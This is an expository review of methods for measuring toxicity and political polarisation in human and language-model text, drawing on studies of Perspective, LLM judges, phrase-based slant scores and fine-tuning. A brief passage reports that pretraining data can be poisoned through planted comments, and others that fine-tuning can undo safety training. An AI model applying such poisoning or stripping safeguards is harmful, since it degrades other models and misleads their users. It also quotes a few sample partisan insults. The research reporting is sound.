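Two studies of politicians' tweets gave a judge model a definition written for politics. Motte compared five models with human annotators and chose the best, DeepSeek-V3. Motte told it to look for "disrespectful or aggressive language breaking norms of civil political debate" and to exempt civil criticism, however strong.

*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* used a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score tweets from 0 (civil) to 3. A tweet that criticises a policy, a party or a politician's performance scores 0 if it contains no insults, profanity, contempt or delegitimising attacks. "This budget is a disaster for the poor" would therefore score 0. Saying that a party "has no place in our parliament" should score higher, although a toxicity classifier would probably miss it.

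Instructions like these can also push the errors in one direction. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to choose the lower score when unsure and to give unclear tweets a 0, so the study may undercount veiled hostility. They also withheld the politician's name, party and country, which reduces the risk of partisan favouritism but removes context that a human reader would use.

In the HateBench replication, the judge instead produced more false alarms than misses. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini relabel the original texts, and it agreed with the human labels on 86 per cent of them. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. The disagreement rate ranged from 6 per cent for texts written by GPT-3.5 to 29 per cent for those by OPT, an older model from Meta, which complicates comparisons between models. The F1 score also varied by subject and was 0.96 for texts about Christians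 but 0.75 for texts about Asian people.

A judge's labels can also favour a detector from the same developer. When GPT-5-mini labelled the new texts, OpenAI's latest moderation model came first on every measure. On the original texts, which had human labels, TweetHate had the best F1. Becker and colleagues attribute the moderation model's success to OpenAI having made both the judge and the detector. The texts also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this, but it is a good reason to use a judge and a detector from different companies.

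### The case for Perspective

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because Jigsaw was fairly open about the tool. The company published its failure on the sentence "I am a gay man" and then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. It also released training data and model descriptions. Hartmann and colleagues, among Perspective's sharpest critics, accept that its faults are unusually well documented and that this does not make it worse than closed rivals that nobody can inspect.

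The alternatives to Perspective were often weaker. Tonneau and colleagues (2025), whose results Hartmann and colleagues report, tested hate-speech detectors on tweets representative of a whole day on Twitter. Perspective performed very poorly in absolute terms but still beat the academic models, so a researcher who replaced it with one of them might have ended up with worse data.

Different tools also agree fairly well about which tweets are worst. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The correlation with OpenAI's service is better evidence that the scores are accurate, because OpenAI used different data and categories. Unitary trained Detoxify on Jigsaw's data, so Detoxify and Perspective could easily share the same mistakes.

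Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained an open detector that outperforms Perspective on Jigsaw's public comment dataset, and used it to study 89.6 million tweets. Jigsaw's raters labelled that dataset, so the result shows only that the new detector predicts their labels better than Perspective does. It may be no better at recognising political contempt, but because it is open, other researchers can keep a copy and repeat the measurement.

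### After the closure

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and the company will not help users migrate. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026, but researchers were still relying on the service after that. Singh and colleagues published a study in May that used Perspective to score the toxicity of replies to political posts.

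Anyone who checks such a study in 2027 will be able to repeat the statistics if the scores are public, but not the scoring. Another classifier could score the same posts, but if the results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new classifier measures something else. It will also be impossible to produce a RealToxicityPrompts figure comparable to GPT-3's for any language model released after the closure.

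The obvious replacements also have problems. According to its documentation, Detoxify treats profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI could change its moderation model without changing the name, which would cause the same problem as silent retraining. Becker and colleagues avoided this by specifying a dated version, but OpenAI still decides how long that version stays available. For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated and whose version they record.

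To keep a record of how Perspective scored text, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and released the results. The archive holds six scores, including toxicity and insult, for each of 5.9 million texts. It includes RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts, and about a third of it is Jigsaw's own comment dataset. The developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts to see where it agrees with Perspective, which of its thresholds correspond to Perspective's, and whether it wrongly flags text that mentions identity terms, as Perspective did.

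The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive has no scores for texts outside the 77 datasets, such as a new model's campaign speech. It also doesn't show what Perspective would have returned in 2020 or 2023, and older scores survive only where researchers published them. It gives the date and time of each query because Perspective had no public version number.

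## How polarised wording is measured

Toxicity scores do not measure which side a text takes, so researchers use other tools to measure polarised wording. They developed most of these tools for newspapers, television or social media, and have since applied some to text from language models. Some compare vocabulary, some classify a text's political position, and others detect hostility or identify the people a text attacks.

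### Phrases that one party prefers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their vocabulary with that of politicians. One of their examples is the federal tax on the assets of people who have died. Its conservative opponents coined the name "death tax", and Republicans trained members of Congress to say it because "estate tax" sounds like a tax on the wealthy alone. The parties' usage in Congress in 2005 was very different:

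| | "death tax" | "estate tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 365 | 46 |
| Democrats | 35 | 195 |

Newspapers differed in the same way. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

Gentzkow and Shapiro used software to find partisan phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress. The software removed very common words, reduced the rest to their stems and counted each party's two- and three-word phrases. They dropped phrases that newspapers almost never print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and kept the 1,000 that best distinguished the parties. The Republican phrases included "tax relief" and "war on terror", and the Democratic ones included "tax breaks" and "war in Iraq".

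They then turned the phrase counts into a score. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a straight line, with intercept *a*ₚ and slope *b*ₚ, that relates a member's use of the phrase to George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's constituency. The slope is positive for phrases that members from Republican areas prefer. If *f*ₚ is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases in a newspaper, the newspaper's score is

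Σₚ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σₚ *b*ₚ²

The score estimates how Republican a constituency would be if its member of Congress talked like the newspaper. The estimate is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro scored the members themselves, their scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the real vote shares, so ideology accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in scores.

### Log-odds and rare phrases

A simpler way to express how partisan a phrase is uses the log-odds ratio. Suppose a phrase appears 30 times per 10,000 words in one side's text and 5 times in the other's. The odds of the phrase are 30 to 9,970 on one side and 5 to 9,995 on the other, so the log-odds ratio is

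ln[(30 / 9,970) / (5 / 9,995)] ≈ 1.79

A phrase that both sides use equally often gets 0, and swapping the two sides gives −1.79. A researcher can score a whole text by averaging the values of its partisan phrases.

The same calculation works for a choice between two names. Among Republicans who mentioned the tax on inheritances, the odds of "death tax" over "estate tax" were 365 to 46, and among Democrats they were 35 to 195. The log-odds ratio is 3.79. This figure reflects wording alone, because it covers only speakers who chose to talk about the tax. An ordinary phrase list mixes wording with topic, because a phrase can also be associated with a party that raises the subject more often.

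The log-odds ratio is unreliable for rare phrases. If one side uses a phrase once and the other never does, the ratio is infinite, even though a single use is hardly evidence of anything. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count before the calculation. Adding 0.5 lowers the value for the rare phrase from infinity to 1.10, but for the common phrase only from 1.79 to 1.72. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoided the problem by selecting phrases with Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which takes the amount of evidence into account. With 10,000 words from each side, the statistic is about 17.9 for the common phrase and 1.0 for the rare one.

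Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured the partisanship of congressional speech by how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party. After one minute of speech, the chance of a correct guess was 54 per cent in 1873–75, 57 per cent in 1989–90 and 73 per cent in 2007–09. They obtained these figures with a statistical penalty that shrinks poorly supported differences between the parties. Without such a correction, partisanship in the same speeches appears no higher today than in the past, because only one party uses many of the phrases purely by chance.

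### Newer lists and text from language models

Phrase lists go out of date because many of their phrases come from the debates of the time. Many on the 2005 list, such as "private accounts" and "personal accounts", come from the argument about Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system. For their study of Reddit, Wang and colleagues built a new list from the 2021 Congressional Record. Its Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "American rescue plan", and its Republican ones include "gas prices" and "voter ID laws". They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

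In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) applied the method to language models. He took 1,000 two-word phrases for each party from the Congressional Record of 2010 to 2022. He had models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and counted the phrases in their responses. He compared each model with each party using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two frequency distributions and is 0 when they are identical. The score is the model's divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'.

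Rozado tested the method on two models fine-tuned on politically slanted text. LeftwingGPT clearly preferred Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT preferred Republican ones only slightly. One possible reason is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If so, a model that writes ordinary English will look somewhat Democratic. Rozado considers this explanation plausible but unproven.

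A phrase count also doesn't measure the writer's attitude. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the *Chicago Defender* because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. This was largely because the newspaper often printed "African American", a phrase that Democrats in Congress use more than Republicans do. "Grand Ole Opry", the name of a country music show in Nashville, is among the most Republican phrases of 2005.

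The method works much better on large collections than on single texts. Rozado also scored a million news articles from 48 outlets, pooling each outlet's articles for a whole year, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, instead scored single segments of television news, each about 800 words, and compared three methods with the ratings of three trained assistants.

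| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Phrases from Congress | 0.23 |
| Word-choice model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.92 |

The phrase method had worked well on members of Congress, with a correlation of 0.85, so the problem was in transferring it to television. The word-choice model estimates how easily someone could tell a cable segment from broadcast news by its phrases. All three correlations may be higher than they would be for ordinary news, because Dutta and colleagues chose segments from across GPT-4o's range of scores, which included many extreme ones. Even so, 0.23 is very low. A chatbot reply is usually shorter than 800 words, so a phrase score for one reply means little, and researchers should pool hundreds of replies.

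### A partisan sentence without an insult

The 2005 phrase list makes it easy to write a sentence that is strongly partisan but not toxic. The death tax sentence below is invented, and the other sentence is the insult to Democrats from the earlier minimum-wage examples. The toxicity scores are guesses.

| Sentence | Phrases on the 2005 list | Likely toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress should protect private property and deliver tax relief by repealing the death tax." | Three Republican: "private property", "tax relief", "death tax" | Low |
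| "Only a brain-dead Democrat would fall for this job-killing minimum-wage garbage." | One Democratic: "minimum wage" | High |

The phrase method would correctly identify the polite sentence as Republican, but it would count the insult as slightly Democratic, because Democrats talk about the minimum wage more often. The slogan "job-killing" isn't among the top phrases Gentzkow and Shapiro print. A study that used both tools would still misjudge which side the insult came from.

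### Stance classifiers and model ratings

A stance classifier labels a text as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. Developers usually fine-tune a small language model on texts with known labels, such as news articles or politicians' tweets. For a new text, the model calculates a probability for each label. If these are 0.7 for pro-Democrat, 0.1 for pro-Republican and 0.2 for neutral, the classifier outputs "pro-Democrat".

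Wang and colleagues compared their phrase scores with the outputs of seven classifiers. Five were fine-tuned on political text, and two were zero-shot models that judge whether a text implies a given statement, such as "The writer supports the Republicans". The phrase scores correlated positively but modestly with all seven. Wang and colleagues kept the phrase method because anyone can look up which words produced a score, which is hard with a classifier.

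A general language model can do the same task with a prompt. Rozado had GPT-4o-mini label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and averaged the labels as −1, 0 and 1. Dutta and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for a score from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and a short explanation. Because GPT-4o may have political leanings, they repeated the main analysis with four other models with different leanings, and the findings held.

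These methods can recognise a partisan argument that contains no stock phrases, but they mostly measure political position rather than how polarised the wording is. A calm proposal to abolish the minimum wage should get a conservative label even if its wording is neutral. The neutral label is also a problem because it can cover a balanced summary, a recipe and a rant against both parties.

Two texts can also get the same score for different reasons. Dutta and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check each segment for eight features, including support for each party's views, criticism of them, blame and inflammatory language. Together the features explained 73 per cent of the variation in partisanship. Fox News supported Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones, while MSNBC attacked Republican views more than it supported Democratic ones. For text from a language model, this breakdown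 would separate praise for one party from contempt for the other, which a single left–right score can't do.

### Hostility as distance from "hate"

Wang and colleagues measured hostility with word vectors, using a method that Rasmussen and colleagues published in 2024. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Hate" is close to "hostile", "racist" and "intolerance", for example. The software averages the vectors of all the words in a comment and calculates the cosine similarity between this average, **c**, and the vector for "hate", **h**:

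(**c** · **h**) / (|**c**| |**h**|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for the vectors' lengths. With vectors of two numbers, a comment at (3, 4) and "hate" at (0, 1) would have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. Real vectors have many more numbers.

In the original validation, the method matched expert ratings of whether a comment was hostile 74 per cent of the time. It needs no list of insults, so it can detect hostile comments that a dictionary-based method would miss.

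However, an average ignores word order, so "Democrats hate Republicans" and "Republicans hate Democrats" get the same score. The word "hate" also appears in "I don't hate Democrats", and would appear in a campaign speech that promises to fight hate and racism. The method seems better suited to tracking changes across millions of comments, as Wang and colleagues did, than to judging an individual text. It also measures hostility towards any target, political or not.

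### Who the text attacks

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, recorded the targets of hostility. They collected 1.85 million comments on videos from the week after the second American presidential debate of 2024. They kept the most toxic tenth (a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.578), and only from people who had posted at least three such comments, which left 62,598 comments.

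GPT-4.1 then assigned each comment to one or more of 18 target categories, such as Kamala Harris, Donald Trump's supporters, immigrants or the mainstream media. Its instructions were to ignore civil criticism and to use the video's title only when the title made clear who "he" or "they" meant. "Keep your mouth shut, puppet!", posted under a video about both candidates, went into the "unclear" category.

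Lee and Kim checked the labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of targets that both coders chose by the number that at least one chose. If one coder marks Trump and the media and the other marks only Trump, the index is 0.5. Agreement between two human coders was 0.865 on 100 comments, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and human coding was 0.724 on 626. The model was therefore fairly reliable, but clearly less so than a second trained person.

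The labels also produce a score for each commenter. If *L* is the number of attacks on liberal targets and *C* the number on conservative ones, the score is

(*L* − *C*) / (*L* + *C*)

Someone who makes eight attacks on liberals and two on conservatives scores 0.6, and anyone who scores 0.2 or above counts as anti-liberal. The same formula would work for a language model's replies, but the score depends on which categories are counted. Lee and Kim counted four categories as liberal targets and left out the separate category for Joe Biden.

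The toxicity filter removes much of the partisan hostility before the coding begins. "What spice goes best with liberal tears?" is typical of comments with a toxicity score of about 0.21, so the filter would have removed it before GPT-4.1 coded the comments. Losing such comments would be a serious problem in a study of language models, whose hostile replies are often politely worded. Researchers could instead code the targets in all of a model's replies, or in a random sample of them.

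### Shared tests for polarising text

In a shared task, the organisers publish labelled texts and teams compete to predict the labels. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, describe one on polarisation, called POLAR, with 110,656 texts in 22 languages. The organisers took them from social media, news sites and forums, and annotators answered three questions about each:

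- Is the text polarising?
- Is the division political, racial or ethnic, religious, about gender or sexuality, or something else?
- Does the text use stereotypes, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme language, lack of empathy or invalidation?

Most of the systems that teams entered were fine-tuned language models. Naseem and colleagues graded them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The best English results were 0.83 for detecting polarisation, 0.53 for identifying its type and 0.51 for identifying the rhetorical devices. Current systems can therefore often recognise that an English post is divisive, but they are poor at identifying the type of polarisation or the rhetorical devices it uses.

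Human annotators had trouble too. Their agreement, on scales similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.39 for English and only 0.10 for German. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity, since readers interpret sarcasm and political allusions differently. That may be right, but a German detector is still trained on labels on which the annotators hardly agreed.

POLAR's definition of polarisation is much wider than partisan wording. It includes hostility between ethnic or religious groups with no party involved, but would probably miss the polite sentence about the death tax. The organisers also drew some of the Burmese, Polish and Chinese texts from existing collections of toxic or hateful posts, so in those languages a detector might partly learn to recognise toxicity. Because the posts came from online platforms, anyone who uses a POLAR detector on a model's speeches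 should first check it against human labels for such speeches.

### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test for chatbot replies. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Comparing the replies to the different versions shows whether a model becomes more biased when the user's wording is more charged.

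A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each reply on five axes and then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
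| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side when the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Escalation and invalidation are the axes closest to polarised wording. A model would be escalating if it adopted "racist border militarization" as its own description and added that the policy was barbaric.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of the then-new GPT-5. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. The most common problems were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their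 predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero either.

OpenAI also applied the grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies in the sample had nothing to do with politics. Zu found that politics came up in 3.9 per cent of conversations. If the same share of replies were political, the rate of bias among them could be as high as 0.26 per cent. That rate is still low, but ChatGPT answers so many questions that it could amount to a large number of biased replies.

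A weakness of the design is that OpenAI wrote the definition, tested its own models and used one of them, GPT-5 thinking, as the grader. That model graded its own replies as well as those of the older models, so some of the improvement might come from a preference for its own style. OpenAI checked the grader against the reference answers, but this doesn't rule out such a preference.

Results can vary with the grader. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic describes having GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts from an even-handedness test that Claude models had already graded. The grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

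### Outside the two-party United States

Phrase lists from Congress, classifiers with Democrat and Republican labels, and the liberal–conservative scale don't transfer to other countries. A researcher can build a new phrase list from another parliament's transcripts, and Gentzkow and colleagues mention studies of party differences in Irish and British debates. They also warn that one measure for the House of Commons detected partisanship even in made-up data where speech was unrelated to party. If there are more than two parties, the researcher also has to decide whether to compare each party with every other party separately or with all the others combined.

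Measuring hostility with word vectors in a new language requires vectors for that language and a fresh check against human ratings. Coding the targets of attacks in a new country requires a new list of parties and politicians. OpenAI wrote its test for American English. It says that early results show the same main types of bias in other regions, but it has not published figures for those regions.

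POLAR covers many languages, and its results show that detectors can perform much worse in some than in others. The systems correctly identified 91 per cent of religious polarisation in Hindi but only 37 per cent in Telugu, another Indian language. A team that concentrated on South Asian languages did not reach the top ten in those languages.

*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, which covers the United Kingdom, Hungary and Italy, probably has the measure best suited to multiparty politics. A language model reads each speech, finds every mention of another politician or party, and rates the speaker's attitude to that target. Software then groups the ratings by pairs of parties and averages them, taking the parties' sizes into account. The model has to separate the speaker's attitude to the target from the target's circumstances. For example, "The minister has inherited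 a terrible crisis" contains negative words but doesn't criticise the minister.

In validation, the model did not invent any mentions, and its ratings were accurate to within about 10 per cent of the scale. In two of the three countries, it found at least as many of the real mentions as human coders did. In the British data, the measure was distinct from both incivility and ideological distance. For a speech that a language model wrote for the German Greens, the measure could show separately how hostile the text was to the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the far right. By design, it leaves out what speakers say about their own party, so it would miss a speech that polarised only by praising its own side.

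## What models write on a plain request, and how training changes it

When someone asks a chatbot for a political argument without assigning it a political character, it usually writes less toxic text than people post online. Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, measured the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They gave the model keywords from real posts and asked for an argument, with or without a few example posts. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on posts from Twitter, Reddit or both. The tweets were replies to members of Congress, and the Reddit posts came from Change My View, a closely moderated forum where users ask others to challenge their opinions.

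Perspective gave the texts these mean toxicity scores:

| | Reddit | Both | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.194 |
| Model, zero-shot | – | 0.072 | – |
| Model, few-shot | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Model, fine-tuned | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.180 |

Without fine-tuning, the model's arguments scored less than half as high as the human posts, even when the prompt included example tweets. Fine-tuning on about 2,900 tweets or 1,400 Reddit posts was enough to bring its scores up to roughly the human level.

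Churina and Jaidka report a much larger effect for Reddit. They write that fine-tuning raised toxicity with an effect size of *d* = 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The standard deviations in their table are 0.160 for the fine-tuned model and 0.140 for the human posts, so

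*d* = (0.210 − 0.180) / √((0.160² + 0.140²) / 2) ≈ 0.2

This effect is small. A *d* of 0.8 would require the fine-tuned model's mean to be about 0.30. The paper's effect sizes for two other Perspective scores, respect and compassion, match the table, so the 0.8 is probably a mistake. The paper also describes fine-tuning on the combined posts as amplifying toxicity, but that model scored slightly below the human posts. Fine-tuning produced much more toxic text than prompting did (*d* is about 1.2 for the Reddit version against few-shot text), but that text was hardly more toxic than what people wrote.

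"The human level" is a rough standard here. Perspective gave the tweets and the Reddit posts almost the same mean score, although expert annotators had found incivility in 44 per cent of the tweets and 29 per cent of the Reddit posts of the kind used for fine-tuning.

### What a base model learns from web text

A base model learns from web text how people write about groups they dislike. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested this by having models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". They collected 1,000 sentences of each kind per model and used a classifier to label them positive, neutral or negative. Of the 77 models studied, 56 received only the two words as a prompt. All but four of these were more likely to write something positive after "We are", and all but six were more likely to write something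 negative after "They are".

Hu and colleagues found that, across the 56 models, the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". If 10 per cent of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, for example, about 19 per cent of its "They are" sentences would be. In human sentences from four collections of web text that developers use for training, the odds were 1.70 times as high. In 42 of the 56 models, hostility towards "they" was statistically indistinguishable from this human average. Larger models were very slightly more hostile than smaller ones.

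The test is crude because a negative sentence can be sympathetic to the people it describes, as in "They are starving and nobody will help them". Most of the sentences are also unrelated to political parties. The method measures a general habit of favouring "us" over "them", which is closer to affective polarisation than to toxicity.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined toxic web text more directly, by training models on different amounts of it. Each model had about a billion parameters and was trained on the same clean web text, plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts in the training data ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the output with Perspective. The table gives the results on prompts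 from RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the model much more toxic before any treatment. Surprisingly, every treatment then worked better on this model than on the one trained without the posts, and it ended up the less toxic of the two. This gives developers a reason to question filtering toxic text out of their training data.

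The explanation that Li and colleagues offer concerns how a model represents toxicity. Inside a model, a text is a long list of numbers, and a property such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space those numbers define. Steering pushes the numbers away from the toxic direction while the model writes. A model has far more properties to represent than it has independent directions, so some directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of property *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

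max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other properties *j*

Entanglement ranges from 0, when software can change a property without affecting any other, to 1, when it can't. Li and colleagues tested the idea in a miniature model, where rare properties were highly entangled but became less so as the training data included more examples of them. A model trained on little abusive text may therefore represent toxicity together with unrelated properties, so that removing toxicity damages the others. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read the full-size models' internal numbers recognised toxic text more accurately when the model had been trained with 4chan posts.

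The result comes from very small models, and none of the tests involved a political request. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data, and it rose again above that share. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Large commercial models already train on a great deal of abuse, even in filtered web text, and it is unclear whether adding more would help them.

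Developers also don't fully control the text a base model is trained on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders could feasibly plant harmful text in training data by posting it in websites' public discussion sections. A campaign that floods comment pages with partisan abuse might therefore influence later models as well as human readers.

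### What instruction tuning suppresses

Instruction tuning makes models less toxic, though the size of the reduction varies widely. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They used 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted an output as toxic if a hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5. They then trained the instruction-tuned versions further on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers with no deliberately toxic content.

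| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Hawkins and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut the share of toxic outputs by between a third and nine tenths in four models. They could not make this comparison for Microsoft's Phi models, whose base versions had not been released. The toxicity rates before and after tuning are much higher than a plain request would produce, because they chose 1,000 of the prompts for their severe toxicity. On a random sample of prompts, the rate for Gemma-2-2B fell from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent. A hate-speech classifier would also probably miss most insults to politicians.

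Hu and colleagues found a similar change in the "We are" and "They are" sentences. Instruction-tuned models were less hostile to "they" than base models from the same families, but they favoured "we" about as much. Preference-tuned models, which are trained towards the answers that people rate higher, showed less hostility and less favouritism. Some of that reduction may be due to the prompt. Many chat models can't continue a two-word prompt, so Hu and colleagues gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence that began "We are" or "They are". Among the few models that could handle both kinds of prompt, the longer one made some less hostile and one more hostile.

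Hostility also persisted in ordinary use. In two public collections of conversations with chatbots, Hu and colleagues found that chatbots' sentences beginning "They are" had 57 per cent higher odds of being negative than those beginning "We are", compared with 158 per cent higher odds for users' sentences. Some of the chatbots' hostility may be a response to what users wrote.

### How fine-tuning brings hostility back

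Instruction tuning seems to hide a model's ability to write abuse more than remove it. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of training bypassed the internal mechanism for toxic text but left it in place. That would explain why training on the harmless Dolly examples undid so much of the reduction in toxicity in five of the six models that Hawkins and colleagues tested. Gemma-2-2B lost nearly all of its improvement, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its own base version.

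Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may forget their safety training, which should return them to the level of their base versions, or they may learn new patterns from the Dolly examples, which should bring them all to a similar level. The figures partly fit both explanations. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B finished just below their base versions, as forgetting would predict. But the gap between the most and least toxic of the six models also shrank, from 5.7 percentage points to 3.0, as the second explanation would predict, and forgetting alone can't explain why Gemma-2B rose past the level of its base version.

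The effects of fine-tuning are also hard to predict from its purpose. Hawkins and colleagues tested modified models that volunteers had published on the website Hugging Face. A Llama-2 model that someone had "uncensored", meaning trained to refuse fewer requests, produced toxic text for 10 per cent of prompts, but a Gemma-2-2B model modified for the same purpose did so for only 0.8 per cent. None of the volunteers reported safety tests on their models' pages. A campaign that fine-tunes a model on its own courteous newsletters could therefore make the model ruder, and would need to test it to find out.

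Partisan text has a stronger effect. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three older model families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, then repeated the sentence test. The odds ratio for negative sentences about "they" rose from 1.83 to 6.50. If 10 per cent of the "We are" sentences were negative, the share of negative "They are" sentences would rise from about 17 to 42 per cent. Favouritism towards "we" also increased, but by less. After fine-tuning on the Republican tweets, GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." After the Democratic tweets, it wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

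BLOOMZ is the most informative case because it is the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. Before adaptation it showed no hostility to "they" at any of the four sizes tested, and afterwards it was hostile at all of them. A lack of hostility in a model at release is therefore weak evidence about what it will write once a partisan group has adapted it.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 after removing positive sentences about "us", negative sentences about "them", or both from the tweets. Removing half of these sentences made little difference, but removing all of both kinds brought hostility and favouritism down to about the level of the original GPT-2, or lower. It therefore seems possible to train a model on partisan text without making it more hostile, but only after very thorough cleaning. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether models trained on the cleaned tweets still used partisan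 vocabulary. The models might well have done so, since a sentence like "Congress must repeal the death tax" contains neither "we" nor "they" and would have stayed in the data.

In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a somewhat newer model, Llama-2 Chat, on discussions from 16 political and conspiracy-minded Reddit communities. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments on a scale from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned model scored 3.87 for credibility when its prompt included the post's title and the community's name, while real replies scored 3.71. With so few raters and comments, that difference could easily be due to chance. The original model, given the same prompt, wrote the most provocative replies, which scored 4.03. The prompt had asked for something "engaging" and "thought-provoking", so an instruction can affect tone as much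 as fine-tuning does. The paper is weak evidence for anything more precise, because it gives two conflicting accounts of the training and reports no toxicity scores.

### What politeness instructions remove

When Churina and Jaidka asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to be polite, the mean toxicity of its text hardly changed. It went from 0.072 to 0.066 without examples and from 0.073 to 0.076 with them. The text was already mild, so there was little toxicity to remove.

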